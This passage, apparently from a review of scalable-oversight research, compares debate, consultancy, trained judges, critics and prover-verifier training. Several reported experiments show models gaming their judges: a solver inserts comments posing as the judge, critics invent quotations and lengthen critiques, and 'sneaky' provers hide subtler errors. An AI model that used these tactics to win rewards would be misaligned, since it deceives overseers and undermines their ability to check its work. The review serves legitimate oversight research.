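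When mainstream judges began with the right verdict and the consultant argued for the wrong one, they ended with the right verdict in 39.5% of sessions, compared with 60.9% for sceptics. Mainstream judges switched from a right verdict to a wrong one in 8.6% of their debates, compared with 22.9% of their consultancies, possibly because a debate includes someone defending the correct answer.

Debate's 4.7-point lead among sceptics could be due to chance (p = 0.2), as could the difference between the two groups in debate's effect (p = 0.13). The groups differed in belief rather than ability, and their initial accuracy was similar. The study therefore shows that debate can help people with opposing views, but not whether it helps better judges more.

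The 7-point gain is much smaller than the 28-point gain on stories. These judges started with some knowledge of the subject, and both debaters could find real sources to cite. People might also find it harder to judge debates between the more persuasive models of 2026.

### Model judges with human profiles

The same researchers tested whether a model could stand in for the human participants. They gave GPT-4o a persona for each participant, listing age, gender, education, type of area they lived in, politics and beliefs about COVID-19.

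| Judge | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, no persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona unknown to the debaters | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a persona known to the debaters | 78.5% |

The personas raised GPT-4o's accuracy by 7.5 to 8.7 points without any change to the model. This is surprising because half the personas included sceptical beliefs about the disease. The experiment does not establish why accuracy rose.

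Higher accuracy did not make the model imitate the participants better in debate. GPT-4o gave the same verdict as the human judge on 67.9% of claims without a persona and 66.1% with one. If two judges with these accuracies made their mistakes independently, they would agree on about 58% and 61% of claims, respectively. Personas raised agreement in consultancy from 52.2% to 64.7%, but the debate results still give laboratories reason to be wary of using such a model to predict how people would judge a debate.

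Without a persona, a small Qwen model did as well as the more capable GPT-4o. Of the models, Qwen also gained the most from debate, scoring 19 points higher than with consultancy.

### Whether more able people would gain more

None of the studies covered here independently measured each person's reasoning ability or expertise and then compared how much people at different levels gained from a protocol. They therefore offer only indirect evidence on whether better human judges and better protocols are complements.

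In the one-turn experiment, workers who did well with only the text also tended to do well when they had extracts and arguments (a correlation of 0.43). Workers' accuracy rose by about 4 points between their first ten tasks and their last ten. The increase was about the same with and without arguments, so practice did not make the arguments more useful to them.

The two experiments from 2022 also allow a rough comparison between more and less carefully selected judges. The judges in the second experiment were the best half of a pilot group and had more time with the story. Arguments still lowered their accuracy by about 3 points under the first payment scheme, similar to the loss in the first experiment. But the experiments also differed in the rebuttals, the payments and the option to abstain.

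Other evidence suggests that weaker judges gain more from debate. Khan and colleagues found that their 21 judges differed less in accuracy under debate than under consultancy, mainly because some judges were much better than others at catching a consultant who defended the wrong answer. If debate brings the weakest judges closer to the strongest, it partly substitutes for selecting better judges.

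However, each judge gave only about 45 verdicts, and about a quarter of those involved a consultant with the wrong answer. With so few cases, some of the wider spread in consultancy scores may be due to chance.

Michael and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how much judges differed under each protocol. When GPT-4 argued, their estimates imply that a judge one standard deviation above average would be right 97% of the time in consultancy, and a judge one standard deviation below average would be right 52% of the time. In debate, the corresponding figures are 90% and 60%. These estimates are based on only 76 consultancies and 87 debates.

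The model cannot show whether the same is true when people argue, because it uses human debate as its reference point and allows judges to differ more in the other settings but not less. Human debate was therefore bound to show the smallest differences between judges.

Better judges could still improve the results of debate. Together, the two best judges in that experiment judged 36 human debates, all correctly. In 38% of the wrong verdicts on human debates, the judge had overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater. In a third of them, the judge had ended the debate after one round or immediately after changing sides. More attentive judges might avoid these mistakes, but so might a rule requiring another round before the verdict.

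Khan and colleagues' second week of testing could support a small direct test of whether weaker judges gain more from debate. Each of the 30 recruits judged 24 hard questions, half with debate and half with consultancy, before nine of the weaker judges left the study. Those nine could be compared with the other 21, but they gave only about 108 verdicts per protocol, so the comparison could detect only a difference of roughly 13 points or more.

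## Training debaters on a judge's verdicts

In most experiments so far, the debaters were prompted models. Selecting the best of 16 drafts favoured persuasive arguments, but only among drafts the model might have written anyway. Reinforcement learning makes winning arguments more frequent over many steps, so a model can end up relying on tactics it hardly ever used at the start. If exploiting a weakness in the judge wins debates, the model is likely to learn to do it. A protocol that works with prompted models may therefore fail once the verdict becomes a reward.

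Training also shifts the goal from the judge's accuracy to the debater's. Kenton and colleagues plan to keep only the trained model's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so the judge's accuracy matters as a means of making that answer correct more often. Anthropic's 2023 experiment and a 2024 New York University study assigned each debater an answer, so they measured only the judge's accuracy.

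### A judge trained alongside its debaters

The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes debaters made from a fine-tuned version of Claude 2. For each question about a hidden story, the model argued for each of two answers, writing each argument without seeing the other. The winning argument received a reward equal to the judge's margin of preference, and the losing argument received an equal penalty.

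In the initial runs, the researchers trained only the debater. When arguing for the wrong answer, it learned to open by conceding that the other answer might look correct at first glance, which the judge favored. The researchers then trained the judge alongside the debater, on debates paired with the correct answers, and this opening was no longer a problem. They tested the judge on 500 new questions.

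| Training step | Judge reading debates | Judge without debates, trained on the same questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.1% | 67.2% |
| 25 | 74.7% | 66.0% |
| 50 | 77.7% | 67.0% |

Each step's figure averages over the same range of debaters, so the gain of 4.6 points comes from training the judge. The judge without debates did not improve on new questions, which suggests that the judge with debates got better at weighing arguments. Training also made the debaters more persuasive, but stronger debaters did not clearly make verdicts more accurate. When one debater was much stronger than the other, accuracy depended heavily on which of them had the correct answer, though less so with the trained judge.

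### Self-play before a fixed judge

Arnesen, Rein and Michael did the reverse in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*. They first trained the judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo, then kept it fixed while the debaters learned.

The researchers first trained the debater, a small open model called Llama 3 8B, to imitate transcripts of debates by people and by GPT-4 models. They then had it debate copies of itself. At each turn it wrote two versions of its speech, and the researchers played out the debate from both. They trained the model to prefer the version that left the judge more confident in the answer it was defending, which did not require knowing which answer was correct.

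Training raised the debater's win rate against other saved versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy on 433 test questions rose by 4 percentage points. Since the judge had not changed, the improvement came from the debaters, probably in part because the trained debater quoted almost twice as many words from the story.

The researchers trained consultants in the same way. The judge sided with the untrained consultant 36% of the time and with the trained one about half the time, but its verdicts became no more accurate. The consultants seem to have quoted less as training went on, and 98% of what the final consultant quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

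Arnesen and colleagues also had GPT-4o, which had played no part in the training, judge the arguments. Debaters' win rates with GPT-4o had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates under the original judge. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so some of what they had learned worked mainly on the judge they were trained on.

### A judge who agreed too readily

Before it was trained as a judge, GPT-4-Turbo agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they defended the correct answer in only half the cases. In Khan and colleagues' experiments, the same model agreed with the strongest consultants more than 90% of the time.

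A judge who agrees with the consultant 90% of the time in assigned consultancy can be right in at most 60% of cases, by accepting every correct answer and 80% of the wrong ones. Debate removes this problem because the judge cannot agree with both sides. Part of debate's 22-point lead in the study therefore came from a judge who was too easily persuaded, and a better judge could have closed that part of the gap without an opponent.

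Arnesen and colleagues trained their judge on human verdicts, which made it more accurate and brought its confidence closer to its accuracy. With this judge, debate led ordinary consultancy by 9 points. Their debaters were also much weaker than Khan and colleagues', so the judge may not explain the whole difference between the two studies' results.

They then added two baselines to find out where the 9 points came from. The table gives the judge's accuracy averaged over all stages of the debaters' and consultants' training.

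| What the judge read | Accuracy | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% | |
| A consultant for each answer, judged separately and averaged | 72% | 4 points |
| A consultant for each answer, read together (double consultancy) | 75% | 3 points |
| Debate | 77% | 2 points |

Averaging helps because it cancels out a judge's tendency to believe or doubt every consultant. Reading the two cases together lets the judge compare them. Only the last 2 points depend on having an opponent, and they include any benefit from training against one. Judges were just as accurate after one-round debates.

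In a preliminary report from July 2024, the same NYU Alignment Research Group had found that more skilled debaters led to more accurate verdicts, but more skilled consultants did too when the judge heard one consultant for each answer. The report covered only one-round debates.

Training the judge raised accuracy by 4.6 points in one experiment. In the other, training the debaters raised it by 4 points, and simply having an opponent added 2. The two experiments used different judges and debaters, so this ranking is rough.

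### Rewards from a judge working alone

Researchers have since turned to tasks in which the model chooses its own answer, and measured whether training improves that answer. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school mathematics with no opponent and varied the judge. The judge saw the problem and the solution but not the correct answer. Wang set each judge's threshold so that it initially accepted 80% of correct solutions.

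The table shows what happened to a model with 1.5 billion parameters over 150 training steps, using three judges from the Qwen2.5 family.

| Source of the reward | Wrong solutions accepted, start → steps 101–150 | Model's accuracy, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B judge | 56% → 98% | 61% → 43% |
| 3B judge | 36% → 78% | 61% → 59% |
| 7B judge | 22% → 54% | 61% → 61% |
| Correct answers | | 61% → 65% |

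Training on the largest judge's verdicts did not harm the model, as training on the smallest judge's had, but it did not detectably improve it either. The share of wrong solutions that the largest judge accepted also more than doubled. In one of these, the model correctly worked out that Peter, Quincy and Randy had drawn 8, 28 and 5 pictures, but added these up to 31 instead of 41. The 7B judge gave the solution a reward of 0.82.

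A judge's size does not reliably predict how hard it will be to fool during training. Wang trained a smaller model against judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three families, and by the end the judges accepted 47%, 76% and 89% of its wrong solutions. A test before training may not identify the best judge either. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026), four judges did about equally well on such a test, but the more capable ones were harder to evade during training.

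Kenton and colleagues argue that reward hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the model in training. Wang's results suggest that the judge's own skill may matter more than its lead over the model. A 0.5B model learned to fool a 3B judge in about 26 steps, while a 1.5B model needed about 90 steps to fool a 7B judge, although the first judge had the larger lead. Wang tested only 12 pairings of model and judge, too few to establish whether skill or lead matters more. The judge was at least as large as the model in all but one pairing, so the experiment provides little evidence about the weaker judges that scalable oversight has to rely on.

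A judge trained together with the model still needs to be capable. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (2026) found that larger judges consistently learned better rewards, and that on some tasks the judge had to be much larger than the model to match the results of training on checkable answers.

### Adding a critic to the training

Kenton and colleagues tested whether an opponent would make up for a weaker judge. In their 2026 experiments, they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class and used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The judge alone solved 66.7% of the test problems. The model in training solved slightly fewer at first but soon solved more.

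In the baseline, the judge read only the model's solution. In debate, the judge also read a critique written by the same model. The model's reward for the critique was one minus its reward for the solution.

| Source of the reward | Highest accuracy of the model's solutions |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic raised the model's peak accuracy by 2.1 points, about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on correct answers. It also kept accuracy near that peak as training continued, whereas with the judge alone, accuracy fell while reward kept rising. This second effect matters more in practice because developers who lack an answer key cannot see when accuracy starts to fall, so they cannot stop training at the right moment.

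Without a critic, the model learned to insert comments in which it posed as the judge or the opponent. These comments appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In debate, the model still took shortcuts but didn't develop these tricks, and the judge kept working through the solutions step by step.

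Other changes to the protocol did not have this effect. When the judge chose between two solutions instead of grading one, the model learned to exploit the judge even faster. When solutions had to be written in short, numbered steps, accuracy peaked at a lower level and then fell quickly.

### The critic learns to exploit the judge too

A critic trained with this reward benefits whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. Kenton and colleagues told the critic in their standard prompt to confirm correct solutions. The critic often did so early in training, but later it almost always attacked the solution.

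In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues report that the model's accuracy then collapsed. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a strong enough judge might make longer critiques safe, in which case a better judge could replace this part of the protocol.

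The critic behaved worse when the judge was weaker and did not reason step by step. It invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. With this judge, adding the solver's rebuttal raised the model's accuracy almost to the level reached with the ordinary judge and no rebuttal. But the rebuttals also had faults, such as capital letters and accusations against the critic.

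Another test suggests that the judge limits what a critic can achieve. The researchers trained a critic using correct answers while the solver stayed fixed. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong well when that was its only task, but it improved slowly when it had to convince the judge of the correct verdict. It could recognise errors that it struggled to convince the judge of, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or too rarely changed its verdict. If so, a more receptive judge would make the critic more valuable, and improvements to the judge and the critic would complement each other.

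The critic's dishonesty matters less if developers discard the critic after training. Kenton and colleagues compare its role to that of a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. Training with such a critic works only if its false objections do not stop the judge from rewarding correct solutions.

### Whether the critic has to improve

The research group Arcadia Alignment got a different result in 2026 with a cheaper substitute for training. They sampled 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated what would happen if the solver or the critic submitted the best of several samples, as scored by the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the solutions and critiques, and weaker open models judged them.

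On programming problems, choosing solutions that a lone judge rated highly lowered accuracy, but doing so after adding a critic raised it. Choosing the most damaging critiques made no significant difference compared with using ordinary ones. Rebuttals raised accuracy on programs and ARC puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs, where letting the solver think longer worked better than debate.

In Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs, by contrast, a critic that did not learn was no better than no critic. Both results could be right, because picking the best of 20 solutions can't produce a tactic the model never uses, while training gives a model many steps to discover what a fixed critic misses. Arcadia Alignment's main analysis also covered only 28 questions, too few to rule out a small benefit from better critiques.

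Another approach is to check the critic's objection before rewarding it. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic names a requirement that the answer probably fails to meet, and an external validator checks whether the answer meets it. If the validator is reliable, the critic should gain little from a false objection.

Theoretical guarantees do not ensure success in training either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained models on prover-estimator debate, which was designed to handle obfuscated arguments. They report that incentives went wrong even though they matched the rewards closely to the theory.

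### Training the checker on known answers

Prover-verifier training improves the judge and the model in turn. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used it on school mathematics with GPT-4-family models, in rounds of two stages.

1. A small verifier learned from the correct answers to tell right solutions from wrong ones.
2. A larger prover learned to write solutions that the verifier accepted. In its "helpful" role it earned rewards for correct solutions, and in its "sneaky" role for wrong ones.

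The next verifier then trained on the sneaky solutions, and over the rounds the verifier became harder to fool. People checking solutions under time pressure became more accurate on the helpful solutions but less accurate on the sneaky ones, whose errors had become subtler.

The model lost accuracy as a result. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put Kirchner and colleagues' result at about 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be correct. They tried to avoid this loss by having one model solve the problem and a second rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to check, while keeping the same answer. This system scored 56.9%, almost the same as the solver's 57.0%, while an ordinary prover scored 22.3%. They did not test whether people found the rewritten solutions easier to check. A preliminary run with a smaller verifier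 produced only limited improvements in clarity, so the verifier's quality may matter here too.

*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) rewards a model for sound reasoning steps as well as correct final answers. A second model acts as the judge and learns to spot faulty steps. On the 2024 AIME competition, this raised the scores of two small models by 7.3 and 10.0 points over training without the judge. Like prover-verifier training, the method depends on known answers, which keep the judge from drifting but are missing for the tasks where people most need scalable oversight.
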